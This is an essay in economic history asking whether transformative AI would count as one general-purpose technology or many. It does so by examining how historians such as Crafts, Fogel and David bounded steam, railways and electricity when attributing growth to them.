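# Would transformative AI be one general-purpose technology or many? How economic historians draw the boundaries of a technology

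## How growth is attributed to a technology, and why the count matters

Economic historians credit much of the growth of the last two and a half centuries to a small number of technologies, most often steam, electricity, and information and communications technology (computers, software and telecommunications). Economists call such far-reaching technologies general-purpose technologies, and some now include artificial intelligence. Others expect more from AI than from any single past invention and compare it with the Industrial Revolution, the shift to factories, machinery and sustained growth that began in Britain in the eighteenth century.

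How much growth a historian credits to a technology depends on what the historian counts as part of it. "Steam" can mean only the engine that drove a mill, or also the locomotive and the steamship. "Electricity" can mean only the generating station, or also the motor on each machine and the factory rebuilt around those motors. The same difficulty arises with AI. If AI systems could one day do all the work that people now do, from drafting contracts to mending pipes, would that be one new technology, like steam or electricity, or many technologies with a common label? The answer determines which past episode makes a sensible comparison, and so how large an effect to expect.

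### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the idea of a general-purpose technology into growth theory with "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?", a paper that circulated from 1992 and appeared in 1995. They gave three criteria. The first is wide use. Electricity lights houses, drives machine tools and runs computers, so almost every industry buys it. The second is continued improvement, as with the computer, which engineers have been making faster and cheaper for decades. The third is complementary innovation, meaning that the technology prompts its users to invent things that make it more valuable. Cheap electric power led manufacturers to develop the refrigerator, the washing machine and the vacuum cleaner, and households with these machines bought more electricity.

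None of the criteria has a threshold, and economists disagree about how many technologies meet them. Some recognise two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought that every period had a handful. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a review of this literature by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, uses a longer list of six characteristics. Its short definition begins with "a single technology, or closely related group of technologies", but whoever does the counting has to judge how closely related the members of a group must be.

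### Two sizes of comparison for AI

The term transformative AI comes from a different discussion, about which future AI systems most deserve a philanthropist's attention. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in several ways. It could do, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of total wages worldwide. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives the transition. Or it could be the main driver itself, for instance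 as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

Growth is hard to attribute when AI does the science behind another technology. If AI systems invented a very cheap source of energy, and that energy remade the economy, a historian following the usual practice would probably credit the energy source. The AI would still count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four existing definitions, Karnofsky's among them, and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They proposed three levels in their place, all of which involve change that no motivated group could in practice reverse:

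- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- Radically transformative AI also produces radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

"Transformative AI" without an adverb means something like electricity to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, and something like the Industrial Revolution, a much larger change, to Karnofsky. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the term misunderstand it. He blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy had in mind. On six measures of human empowerment and well-being that he charted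 over recorded history, the transition after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the Black Death, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

Economists also move between calling AI a general-purpose technology and calling it an industrial revolution. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) calls AI a likely general-purpose technology and, two sentences later, suggests that we may be living through a fourth industrial revolution as groundbreaking as the earlier ones. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, groups AI with steam, electricity and computing. One argument for also calling it a revolution is that AI may raise the productivity of research itself, since Crafts holds that the essence of the first industrial revolution was a new method of invention. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial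 intelligence*, keeps the categories separate. He argues that general-purpose technologies usually change societies gradually, while AI that replaced human labour in most domains would be a "revolutionary" technology, with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as its closest parallels.

One of the two categories contains the other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a scheme by the economist Robert Ayres, who divided the years since 1770 into five technological transformations and equated the first two with the first industrial revolution. Their table places steam power, factories and railways inside those two. Under this scheme, comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution means comparing it with a group of technologies rather than a single one like electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone waver on whether a single technology could have produced the Industrial Revolution. They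 write that there is no clear evidence that any single technology has caused change on the radical scale, but a few pages later they write that steam power appears to have driven the Industrial Revolution, at least initially. Both can be true if steam began the Industrial Revolution and a group of technologies completed it, but we would still need to know how much of the growth to attribute to steam.

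### Growth accounting

The usual method for putting a number on this is growth accounting, to which the American economist Robert Solow gave a theoretical basis in 1957. It starts from a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs:

*Y* = *A* × *K*ᵃ × *L*¹⁻ᵃ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and *L* is labour. *A* is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of all inputs combined. The exponent *a* measures how strongly output responds to capital. If *a* is one third, then 1 per cent more capital raises output by a third of 1 per cent. Nobody can observe *a* directly, so historians assume that competition pays every input what it adds to output. In that case *a* equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, note that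 historical studies usually put it somewhere between 0.25 and 0.40. Dividing by labour and taking growth rates gives the basic equation:

growth of *Y*/*L* = *a* × growth of *K*/*L* + growth of *A*

The left side is the growth of labour productivity. The first term on the right is capital deepening, the growth of capital per worker weighted by capital's share of income. The second is TFP growth, which economists also call the residual because they calculate it by subtraction. It reflects new technology and anything else the measured inputs miss, such as economies of scale, a better allocation of workers between industries, and errors in the data.

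The size of the residual depends on what the analyst counts as an input. Crafts and Woltjer report that output per hour worked in the United States grew by 3.30 per cent a year between 1913 and 1950. Capital deepening accounts for 0.61 points of this and the residual for 2.69, or about four fifths. If the analyst also counts the rise in schooling as an improvement in labour input, the residual falls by 0.42 points to 2.27, while total growth stays the same.

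To credit growth to one technology, analysts divide the terms further. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel did this for American computing in 2000, and Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied their approach to British steam. Both capital and TFP split into a part that belongs to the technology (*t*) and a part for everything else (*o*):

growth of *Y*/*L* = *a*ₜ × growth of *K*ₜ/*L* + *a*ₒ × growth of *K*ₒ/*L* + *w*ₜ × growth of *A*ₜ + *w*ₒ × growth of *A*ₒ

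The technology's contribution is the sum of the two terms marked *t*. One is capital deepening in the technology's own equipment, weighted by the share of national income which that equipment earns. The other is own TFP growth, the productivity growth of the industry that makes or supplies the technology, weighted by that industry's gross output as a share of GDP. (These output weights add up to more than one, because industries sell to each other and gross output counts the same steel at the mill and again inside the car.)

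Suppose the owners of one type of machine receive 2 per cent of national income, and the stock of these machines per worker grows by 5 per cent a year. Capital deepening then contributes 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. If the industry that supplies the machines has 1 per cent of output and its TFP grows by 3 per cent a year, it adds 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 points. The machines therefore contribute 0.13 points in total, which is a tenth of the growth in labour productivity if the economy-wide rate is 1.3 per cent a year.

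Suppose someone then builds a vehicle around the machine. Vehicles earn 3 per cent of income and their stock per worker grows by 4 per cent, which adds 0.12 points to productivity growth. Vehicle makers produce 2 per cent of output and their TFP grows by 2 per cent, which adds another 0.04. If an analyst treats the vehicle as a form of the machine, the machine contributes 0.29 points, more than a fifth of all productivity growth. If the analyst treats the vehicle as a separate technology, the machine contributes 0.13 and the vehicle 0.16. Total productivity growth is 1.3 points either way, and the equation provides no reason to prefer one treatment over the other. Crafts had to make this choice when he added railways to stationary steam engines.

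The weights also explain why new technologies look unimportant at first. When the machine was new and earned only 0.1 per cent of income, a stock that grew by 20 per cent a year would have added 0.02 percentage points to annual growth through capital deepening. Crafts and Woltjer give this as the reason steam, electricity and computing had modest early effects on measured growth, however fast they spread.

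### Spillovers and social saving

When a technology raises productivity in other industries and its owners receive no payment for the gain, economists call that gain a spillover. Electric motors, for example, allowed manufacturers to reorganize their factories, which could raise output by more than the cost of the motors. The equation counts spillovers in the growth of *A*ₒ, the TFP of everything else. A researcher who could identify them would attribute them to the technology instead, leaving total growth unchanged, but Crafts and Woltjer report that there is no generally agreed method for doing so.

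Complementary innovation is one of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology, and it is the one whose results growth accountants are most likely to enter under other headings. An invention that electricity prompted earns its own income, uses its own capital and has its own productivity growth. Electricity's measured contribution to growth includes that invention only if the analyst classes it as electrical rather than "other". Much of the disagreement about how important a technology was comes from how many of the resulting inventions each writer attributes to it.

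Historians of railways developed a different measure, the social saving. Robert Fogel introduced it in a book on American railroads in 1964. It is the extra cost of producing the same output with the next best technology:

social saving = (price by water − price by rail) × quantity carried by rail

Fogel estimated the social saving from American rail freight in 1890 at 4.7 per cent of national product. He meant this as an upper bound, since he assumed that shippers would have sent just as much at the higher price of other transport. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*, adds that such estimates would shrink by about half with a realistic response to price. The economic historian Albert Fishlow, however, thought Fogel's calculation flawed and put the true figure at 10 per cent or more. The corresponding estimate for Mexico in 1910 is 31.5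 per cent. Railways were much the same in both countries, and a large part of the difference comes from what they replaced. Rail saved far more where the alternative was a road than where canals and coastal shipping already existed.

Social saving covers less than the growth accounts do. As Crafts explains, it corresponds roughly to own TFP growth and leaves out capital deepening. Fogel wanted to isolate what railways alone had added, so he did not count the normal profit on railway capital, which investors could have earned elsewhere. For the invented machine, the social saving would be about 0.03 of the 0.13 points a year.

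Growth accounting also differs from social saving in that it counts gains where a technology is produced rather than where it is used. In the late 1990s, Ireland made large amounts of computing equipment, mostly for export. By growth accounting, information and communications technology contributed 3.82 percentage points a year to Irish growth between 1995 and 2000. By social saving, it contributed only 0.39 points a year between 1992 and 1999, because the falling prices benefited foreign buyers.

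Both methods miss substantial benefits. Railway passengers often paid more than they would have paid for older means of travel because they wanted speed that had not been available before, and a comparison of prices misses this gain. Both methods also omit the benefits that follow when cheap transport lets firms cluster together and serve larger markets. Crafts cites simulations in which such effects raise the total benefit of a transport improvement by as much as half.

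### The limit of the accounts

In his steam paper, Crafts notes that growth accounting measures the part of past growth that came through a technology's capital and its suppliers' productivity, not how much faster productivity grew because the technology existed. Answering that question, which he calls "much harder," would require knowing what people would have done without the technology.

In the invented case, the money that bought the machines would otherwise have been invested elsewhere. If the next best investment was nearly as good, the absence of the machine would have lowered growth by little more than the 0.03 points of own TFP growth. Economists call this displacement of other investment crowding out. But if the machine made other investments worthwhile, such as new mills or new towns, growth without it might have been lower by more than 0.13 points. Crafts judged that an estimate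 would need a complex model of both effects.

The width of the category matters here too, perhaps even more than in the accounts. Without the steam engine, mill owners would still have water wheels, but without any engines or wheels they would have only muscle. A wider category leaves fewer substitutes outside it, so the loss from doing without the whole category is greater than the sum of the losses from doing without each part alone. Likewise, an economy without one kind of AI system could turn to another kind or to people, while an economy without any AI could turn only to people.

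### Three grounds for calling something one technology

Before doing any of this arithmetic, an analyst has to decide which equipment and which industries belong together. Writers on general-purpose technologies have based this decision on shared knowledge, on function or on economic effect.

Bekar and colleagues count technologies as bodies of knowledge. Strictly, they define a technology as the knowledge of how to make and use something, and a machine is only one embodiment of it. A general-purpose technology is then a body of knowledge that changes over time, and usually no single device or date marks its beginning. The electronic computer of 1945 was very different from that of 1960, but they count both as one technology. Counting by artefact is a narrower version of the same approach. Other researchers have named recombinant DNA, the joining of DNA fragments from different sources, as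 a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues prefer biotechnology as a whole, including the enzymes that cut DNA and the methods for sorting the pieces. They think a narrow choice leads to unproductive arguments about which component is the real general-purpose technology. Their broader choice also has a drawback, since a body of knowledge has no obvious boundary.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg leaned towards defining a technology by its function. They observed that a general-purpose technology often supplies one generic service, and suggested rotary motion as the steam engine's. Bekar and colleagues object that the early engines produced a back-and-forth motion, which people had known for centuries how to convert into rotary motion, and that one could equally name the function as power in any location. The choice of function affects which technologies belong in the same category. A water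 wheel also supplies rotary motion, so it belongs with the steam engine under the first description but not under the second, because it works only beside a stream.

Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau reserve the term "general-purpose technology" for new ways of making and inventing things that matter enough to leave a "protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues reject this definition for a reason that seems sound. If a lasting effect on the whole economy is part of the definition, nobody can then ask whether general-purpose technologies have such effects. Their example is the laser, which is used in shops, hospitals and observatories and which many later inventions depend on. Lasers fitted into the existing economy without causing upheaval, so Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition would exclude them.

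Definitions of transformative AI are mostly of this last type. *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, contrasts the term with superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, which refer to what a system can do. Karnofsky's test of whether AI can perform most jobs is closer to a count by function. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use knowledge as the criterion when they describe AI as possibly an underlying method that leads to a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

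The three counts can differ for the same event. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that AI might come to perform most economically relevant tasks either as one system of human-level intelligence or as many separate services that together cover those tasks. Both would do the same work, and they might have the same effect on output. Someone who counts by function or by effect would then see one change either way, while someone who counts by knowledge would have to find out how much knowledge the separate services shared.

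## Steam power in Britain: one technology or three

British steam power is a good case for seeing how much the boundary of a technology can affect estimates of its contribution to growth, because Crafts accounted for its uses separately. His 2003 working paper has one account for stationary engines, which drove pumps or factory machinery, and another for railways. The 2004 journal version adds a third for steamships. Each account gives the capital deepening in that kind of equipment and its TFP growth. A reader who doubts that a railway is a form of steam engine can therefore exclude railways and see what remains.

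### Horsepower and coal

The accounts start from the amount of steam power in use. Crafts took most of his figures from John Kanefsky's doctoral thesis of 1979, *The Diffusion of Power Technology in British Industry*, which estimates the horsepower installed at five dates, mainly in mining and manufacturing:

| Year | Steam (thousand horsepower) | Water (thousand horsepower) | Wind (thousand horsepower) | Steam's share of the total |
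|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5 | 70 | 10 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35 | 120 | 15 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165 | 165 | 20 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060 | 230 | 10 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659 | 178 | 5 | 98% |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water until around 1830. Even then, steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock. In 1870 mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services other than transport used almost none.

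The early figures are the least certain. No official returns cover the years between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when the first Factory Acts returns appeared. Kanefsky probably also missed many small workshops that ran on water or wind. If so, steam overtook water later than the table suggests.

The cost of coal explains much of the delay. Thomas Newcomen's engines, which preceded Watt's, burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century about 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century about 2.

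Engineers in Cornwall were building high-pressure engines from the 1810s. The coal they used to pump water out of tin and copper mines came by sea from Wales, so they had good reason to save fuel. They let steam into the cylinder at high pressure, cut off the supply early in the stroke, and let the steam already inside expand to push the piston the rest of the way. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed a smoother motion than the Cornish engine gave. In *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860*, Nick von Tunzelmann (1978) calculated that around 1835 a mill owner would have gained from switching to high pressure only if coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton. Lancashire coal had been cheaper than that since at least the early 1820s. High pressure began to pay in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s.

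### From horsepower to growth

To estimate how much these engines contributed to growth, Crafts needed the growth rate of steam capital, its share of national income, and a measure of how much the engines improved.

The growth rate used is that of horsepower per worker. This is a rough measure of capital, but Crafts argues that it captures what mattered to engine buyers. It became more accurate from the middle of the century because engineers moved from "nominal" horsepower, calculated from the engine's size, to "indicated" horsepower, which reflects the engine's actual output.

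To estimate steam engines' share of national income, Crafts first calculated their total value by multiplying horsepower by the cost of installing one horsepower, which was £60 in 1830 and £15 in 1910. He used this value to work out their share of the capital stock and of the income that capital earned. Between 1870 and 1910 steam engines' share of national income was 2.2 per cent, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Capital deepening therefore added 0.022 × 3.9 = 0.09 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

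The engines' own TFP growth is harder to measure, because nobody recorded the inputs and outputs of steam power as an industry. Crafts used its price instead. If the prices of coal, labour and other inputs stay the same and the price of power falls, then suppliers must be producing more power from each unit of input. The price he chose was the yearly cost of running one horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill, including coal, wages, interest and wear. This was £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, £13.4 in 1850, £8.0 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. For the last period he first removed the effect of general price changes, which turned the £8.0 of 1870 into £7.9 and left the £4.0 of 1910 as it was. The rest is a calculation of social saving, with the engine of 1870 as the older technology:

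£7.9 − £4.0 = £3.9 saved per horsepower per year

£3.9 × 9.659 million horsepower = £37.67 million

£37.67 million = 1.84 per cent of GDP

1.84 ÷ 40 years = about 0.05 percentage points a year

Together with capital deepening, this gives 0.14 points a year for stationary engines between 1870 and 1910.

Like Fogel's figure for railways, the £37.67 million is an upper bound, because it assumes that industry would have used as much power at the 1870 price as it did at half that price. On Crafts's figure of 1.668 million horsepower in use in 1870, the same fall in cost would have saved about £6.5 million, a sixth as much. The calculation also treats Lancashire mills as typical. Mills in places with expensive coal had different costs, although Crafts notes that American costs fell by a similar proportion, just over 80 per cent between the 1820s and the 1890s.

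For 1800 to 1830, the method implies that steam engines became less productive by 0.6 per cent a year, because the cost of steam power in pounds stayed the same while other prices fell, so its real cost rose. Crafts did not believe this and assumed zero TFP growth in the working paper. For the published article, he used an estimate that Cornish improvements were saving coal worth £84,300 a year by the early 1830s, and assumed that there had been no other progress. This raised the contribution of TFP from zero to 0.001 points a year, too little to affect the total.

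### The totals with and without railways

The railway accounts use the same formula with different sources. For TFP growth, Crafts relied on Gary Hawke's *Railways and Economic Growth in England and Wales, 1840–1870* (1970) for the years before 1870 and James Foreman-Peck's *Railways and Late Victorian Economic Growth* (1991) for later years. Both estimated the social saving from railways, which Crafts converted into growth accounts. The table gives contributions in percentage points a year. The 2003 total covers engines and railways, and the 2004 total adds steamships.

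| Contribution to labour productivity growth | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Total, 2003 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Steamships | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Total, 2004 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Before 1830 the boundary makes no difference, because there were no large steam railways and very few steamships. Steam added almost nothing to growth in these years under any definition, which is a problem for accounts of the Industrial Revolution that put the steam engine at the centre.

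Steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth between 1830 and 1850 is five times as large with railways as without them. Crafts's accounts for the British economy put GDP growth at 2.4 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873 and attribute 0.75 percentage points of it to labour, which has a weight of 0.6. Labour input therefore grew by about 1.25 per cent a year and output per unit of labour by about 1.15 per cent. Stationary engines contributed roughly a thirtieth of this growth in output per unit of labour between 1830 and 1850, and engines and railways together contributed about a sixth.

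Almost all of the railway contribution in these two decades came from investment. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 per cent a year from a very small base, and by 1855 the railways' capital stock equalled 30 per cent of GDP. The railways' own TFP growth added only 0.02 percentage points a year, out of a total railway contribution of 0.16. Fogel's measure leaves out investment, so it would count only the 0.02 and reduce the total for steam from 0.20 to 0.04.

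Railways' contribution to British productivity growth peaked between 1850 and 1870, when they were a large industry whose TFP was growing rapidly, at 3.5 per cent a year. They contributed more than twice as much as stationary engines. Steam accounts for about a tenth of British productivity growth in these years if the term covers only stationary engines, and about a third if it also includes railways.

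After 1870, the choice of what to count as steam power affects the trend in its contribution as well as the level. The contribution of stationary engines alone rose from 0.12 to 0.14. The combined contribution of stationary engines and railways fell by almost half, from 0.38 to 0.21, because the main lines were complete and railway capital per worker was hardly growing. With steamships also included, the total fell by only a quarter, from 0.41 to 0.31.

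This matters for an old dispute, in which some economists have argued that British growth slowed in the late nineteenth century because industry had finished adopting steam and electricity was not yet ready to replace it. Crafts doubts that TFP growth in the whole economy slowed by much, if at all, and he does not think steam was responsible where growth did slow. Growth in industrial output per worker fell from 1.5 per cent a year in 1831–71 to 0.8 per cent in 1871–1911, but the contribution of stationary engines rose. In the published article, investment in engines added 0.09 points a year to industrial productivity growth in 1800–30, 0.18 points in 1830–70 and 0.39 points in 1870–1910. (The working paper had figures about half as large, with the same upward trend.) Only the railways, where the building boom was over, could support the view that the age of steam was ending.

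Crafts's general conclusion is that steam contributed most to productivity after 1850 but never dominated growth, and this holds wherever the boundary is drawn. Even counting all three uses, steam added less in its best period than the 0.68 percentage points a year that computing and telecommunications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

### Why a railway might count as steam

Crafts includes railways because they at first depended wholly on the steam engine, and he regards them as an example of a general-purpose technology in the course of development. In the published article he also compares steam with computing. Growth accountants add together hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, and steam too had three main types of capital: stationary engines, railways and steamships.

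The reason is sensible, but it doesn't justify everything the accounts include. A railway is also track, bridges, tunnels, stations, signals and a large organisation to run the trains safely. The railway account covers the capital and profits of the whole industry, and its TFP growth reflects everything that let railways carry more for the same cost. Crafts mentions better track, braking and signalling alongside better engines. So part of the 0.26 points a year that the table attributes to steam from railways in 1850–70 is due to civil engineers and to the managers who worked out how to run more trains on the same line.

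Crafts treats cotton mills differently from railways. He counts only the mill's engine as steam, and puts the spindles, looms and building under "other capital" and productivity growth in spinning under "other TFP". The same rule applied to railways would count only the locomotives. Yet by 1870 steam supplied about 90 per cent of the power in Kanefsky's figures, and most large mills needed an engine as much as a train needed a locomotive.

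Suppose, for illustration, that locomotives made up a fifth of railway capital and accounted for a fifth of the industry's productivity growth. Railways would then contribute 0.03 points a year to steam's total in 1830–50 instead of 0.16, and 0.05 points in 1850–70 instead of 0.26. Steam as a whole would contribute 0.07 and 0.17 points in the two periods, less than half of the published totals. Treating mills like railways instead, by counting the entire steam-powered factory, would have made the total much larger than the published one.

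The argument from dependence also weakens over time. Horses pulled wagons along rails at British collieries long before locomotives existed, and diesel and electric trains later ran on tracks laid for steam. Steam made the railway network worth building, but rail networks and steam engines can exist without each other.

The steamship raises the same question. Early steamships were uneconomic on long routes because the coal they had to carry left little room for cargo. The first continuous steam crossing of the Atlantic took place in 1838, but as late as 1870 steamships could trade profitably only on routes of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s they could steam from Britain to the Far East or California. Engines had become more efficient, and by the 1880s cheap, high-quality steel allowed shipbuilders to make lighter hulls. Crafts includes the fall in hull weight in his estimate of steamship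 TFP growth, so some of the 0.10 points he attributes to steamships for 1870–1910 comes from steelmaking and could also be counted as a gain from steel.

One could also defend the wide boundary by arguing that all three uses drew on a common body of knowledge about steam. This is partly true, since stationary engines and steamships both depended on the move to higher pressure. But improvements often failed to carry over from one use to another. George Corliss, an American engineer, developed a very successful valve system for factory engines and tried it in a locomotive, the *Advance*, in 1851. The system was far too complicated, and the locomotive was a failure. Engineers in Cornwall tried letting steam expand through two cylinders in succession, then abandoned this for a single cylinder. Marine engineers adopted multiple cylinders in the 1850s, and the arrangement became standard at sea.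 Pump designers wanted to save fuel, mill owners wanted steady motion, and locomotive builders wanted as much power as possible for a given weight, and each group built up a partly separate stock of knowledge.

The case for treating steam as a single technology is strongest for the principle of the engine and weaker for the equipment around it. At least one well-known list of general-purpose technologies counts the steam engine, the railway and the iron steamship separately.

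### What steam did for other industries

None of these totals includes spillovers, such as gains in textile mills or cities that no one paid for. In the accounts, these gains are part of TFP growth in the rest of the economy.

Most specialists thought that such gains were negligible before 1850. Textiles are the obvious place to look for them, because cotton was the fastest-changing industry of the period and an early user of steam. Von Tunzelmann examined the main inventions in spinning and weaving and found that inventors had originally developed all the major ones for other sources of power. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, for example, was called the water frame because it ran on a water wheel. The cotton industry would have had its new machines without steam, although mill owners would have had to build more factories beside rivers. Von Tunzelmann estimated the social saving from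 steam in about 1800 at 0.11 per cent of GDP, of the same order as the 0.2 per cent in Crafts's accounts for 1760–1800.

Hawke reached a similar conclusion about early railways. They had little influence on where firms settled, because Birmingham and Manchester had already become industrial centres served by canals. Cheap transport might otherwise have allowed firms to gather in cities, where they could share suppliers and skilled workers.

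The case for spillovers is better after 1850. Von Tunzelmann found that links between steam and textiles became more substantial, and in a few instances cheaper steam power led mills to adopt more automatic machinery. The most detailed evidence, however, is American and concerns the Corliss engine.

Earlier factory engines had trouble keeping a constant speed when the load changed, for example when workers switched several machines on or off. Corliss designed valves that adjusted the amount of steam entering the cylinder to the load. This kept the power steady, and because the valves cut off the steam at the right point, the engine also made better use of the steam's expansion and burned less coal. These improvements shifted the cost advantage decisively from water to steam. Factories no longer had to stand beside a suitable river, so owners could build in cities, near workers, customers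 and suppliers.

Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2004), in *A General-Purpose Technology at Work*, tested this account with detailed data on the location of Corliss engines and waterwheels in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Using a two-stage statistical method, they found that the spread of the Corliss engine helped bring about the large-scale movement of industry into big cities. If firms in cities were more productive because they were close together, part of this gain is a spillover from steam that growth accounting would miss.

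Rosenberg and Trajtenberg measured the link between Corliss engines and population growth, so the link from larger cities to higher productivity rests on other research. They also looked for inventions that the engine had prompted in the industries that used it, because a general-purpose technology is supposed to bring about such complementary innovation. In the 2001 version of the study, they reported finding many claims that steadier motion let mills spin finer yarn, but no compelling first-hand evidence that the engine had caused anyone to redesign machines.

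The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861. Crafts accepts that steam may have brought substantial spillovers after that, both from the Corliss engine and from the steamship, which allowed countries to specialise in what they produced best. He expects that including them would strengthen his main finding, because they would raise steam's contribution in the period when it was already highest. He seems right about the timing, but it is less clear that steam's contribution would remain modest. Nobody has estimated these spillovers for Britain, and estimates for American railways depend heavily on the method used.

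### American railways as a test of the method

Fogel's social saving of 4.7 per cent of national product in 1890 covers all rail freight. His most detailed estimate was for farm products, which accounted for about 2.7 per cent. For long-distance shipments between regions, he compared the cost by rail with the cost by water. For shipments from farms to their nearest markets, he also counted the lost value of land more than about 40 miles from a navigable waterway, where hauling crops by wagon would have made farming unprofitable without railways.

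Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, revisited the question with a model of trade between counties. A new railway line affects counties it does not pass through, because they can now reach more distant customers or face more distant competitors. To capture this, they calculated a "market access" figure for every county, approximately:

market access of county *o* = sum over all other counties *d* of (population of *d*) × (cost of shipping from *o* to *d*)⁻ᶿ

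A county has high market access if it can reach many people cheaply. The exponent θ measures how quickly trade falls as shipping costs rise. Donaldson and Hornbeck built a database of railways and waterways, found the cheapest route between every pair of counties, and estimated how much farmland values rose with market access between 1870 and 1890. They looked at land because workers and capital can move to wherever they earn most, so in their model the gain from a good location goes into the price of land.

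Donaldson and Hornbeck concluded that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 60 per cent. Because land was only one part of the economy, this equals a yearly loss of about 3.2 per cent of national product, only moderately more than the 2.7 per cent that Fogel estimated for agriculture by a very different method.

The large gap appears in manufacturing. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) uses census data on manufacturing by county and industry to estimate that productivity in the American economy would have been roughly a quarter lower in 1890 without railways. Spread over the sixty years from 1830, this is between 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Fogel's 4.7 per cent.

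The difference arises because social saving treats the economy as efficient except for the cost of transport. If every firm already hires workers and buys materials up to the point where the last dollar spent adds exactly a dollar of output, a small expansion brings no extra gain beyond the cheaper freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that many firms stopped short of that point. Suppose a workshop could add $1.25 of output by spending another dollar on labour and materials, but does not because, say, its owner cannot borrow. When a railway makes materials cheaper and customers easier to reach, the workshop expands. The economy gains 25 cents on each extra dollar the workshop spends, in addition to the saving on freight. Railways led to much expansion of this kind, particularly in counties where the gap between cost and added output was large.

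The reliability of the larger figure depends on those gaps. Some of what looks like a gap may be a cost that the census did not record, such as the owner's own work or the risk of expanding. In that case the extra dollar cost more than a dollar, and the gain was smaller. The estimate also holds only if the gaps were lasting, so that firms would not have closed them by other means without the railways.

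Crafts weights each kind of capital by the income it earned, so his totals for British steam, 0.41 and 0.31 points a year, assume as Fogel did that firms produced at the efficient scale. If British firms also stopped short of that scale, cheaper power and transport would have raised output by more than the tables show, and the additional growth would be counted in the residual for the rest of the economy. It would be a mistake to apply the American percentage to Britain, though, because Britain was a small country with canals and a long coastline, and its railways replaced better alternatives than America's did.

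Even if the American gaps were as large as Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate, it would be unclear how much of the gain to credit to the railway. The workshop gained its 25 cents because a railway made expansion attractive, but a bank willing to lend to the owner might have produced the same gain. A historian asking what would have been lost without railways can credit all of it to the railway, but dividing it between the railway and the bank requires a method that neither growth accounting nor social saving provides.

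## Electricity in the United States and the technologies that came with it

American factories adopted the electric motor in the same decades as the assembly line, the single-storey building and new ways of hiring workers. The gains are as hard to divide among these changes as they are between railways and banks, because each change made the others more profitable. The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of a technology that raises productivity only after a delay. Later writers have disagreed about how much of the eventual gain to attribute to electricity.

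### From the shaft to the motor

In *The Modern Productivity Paradox in a Not-Too Distant Mirror*, a long working paper, David (1989) tried to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. He remarked that the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, was just as hard to find in the economic statistics in 1900. The short version, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), made the comparison famous. The light bulb dates from 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Around 1900, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors drove less than 5 per cent of factory machinery. The motors' share reached half about two decades later, and manufacturing productivity began to rise quickly only then, some forty years after the first power stations.

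The layout of steam-powered factories explains much of the delay. One engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep every machine near the engine, and braced the walls to support the shafts. The machines that used the most power had to stand close to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work, and a change in one department could stop the whole plant.

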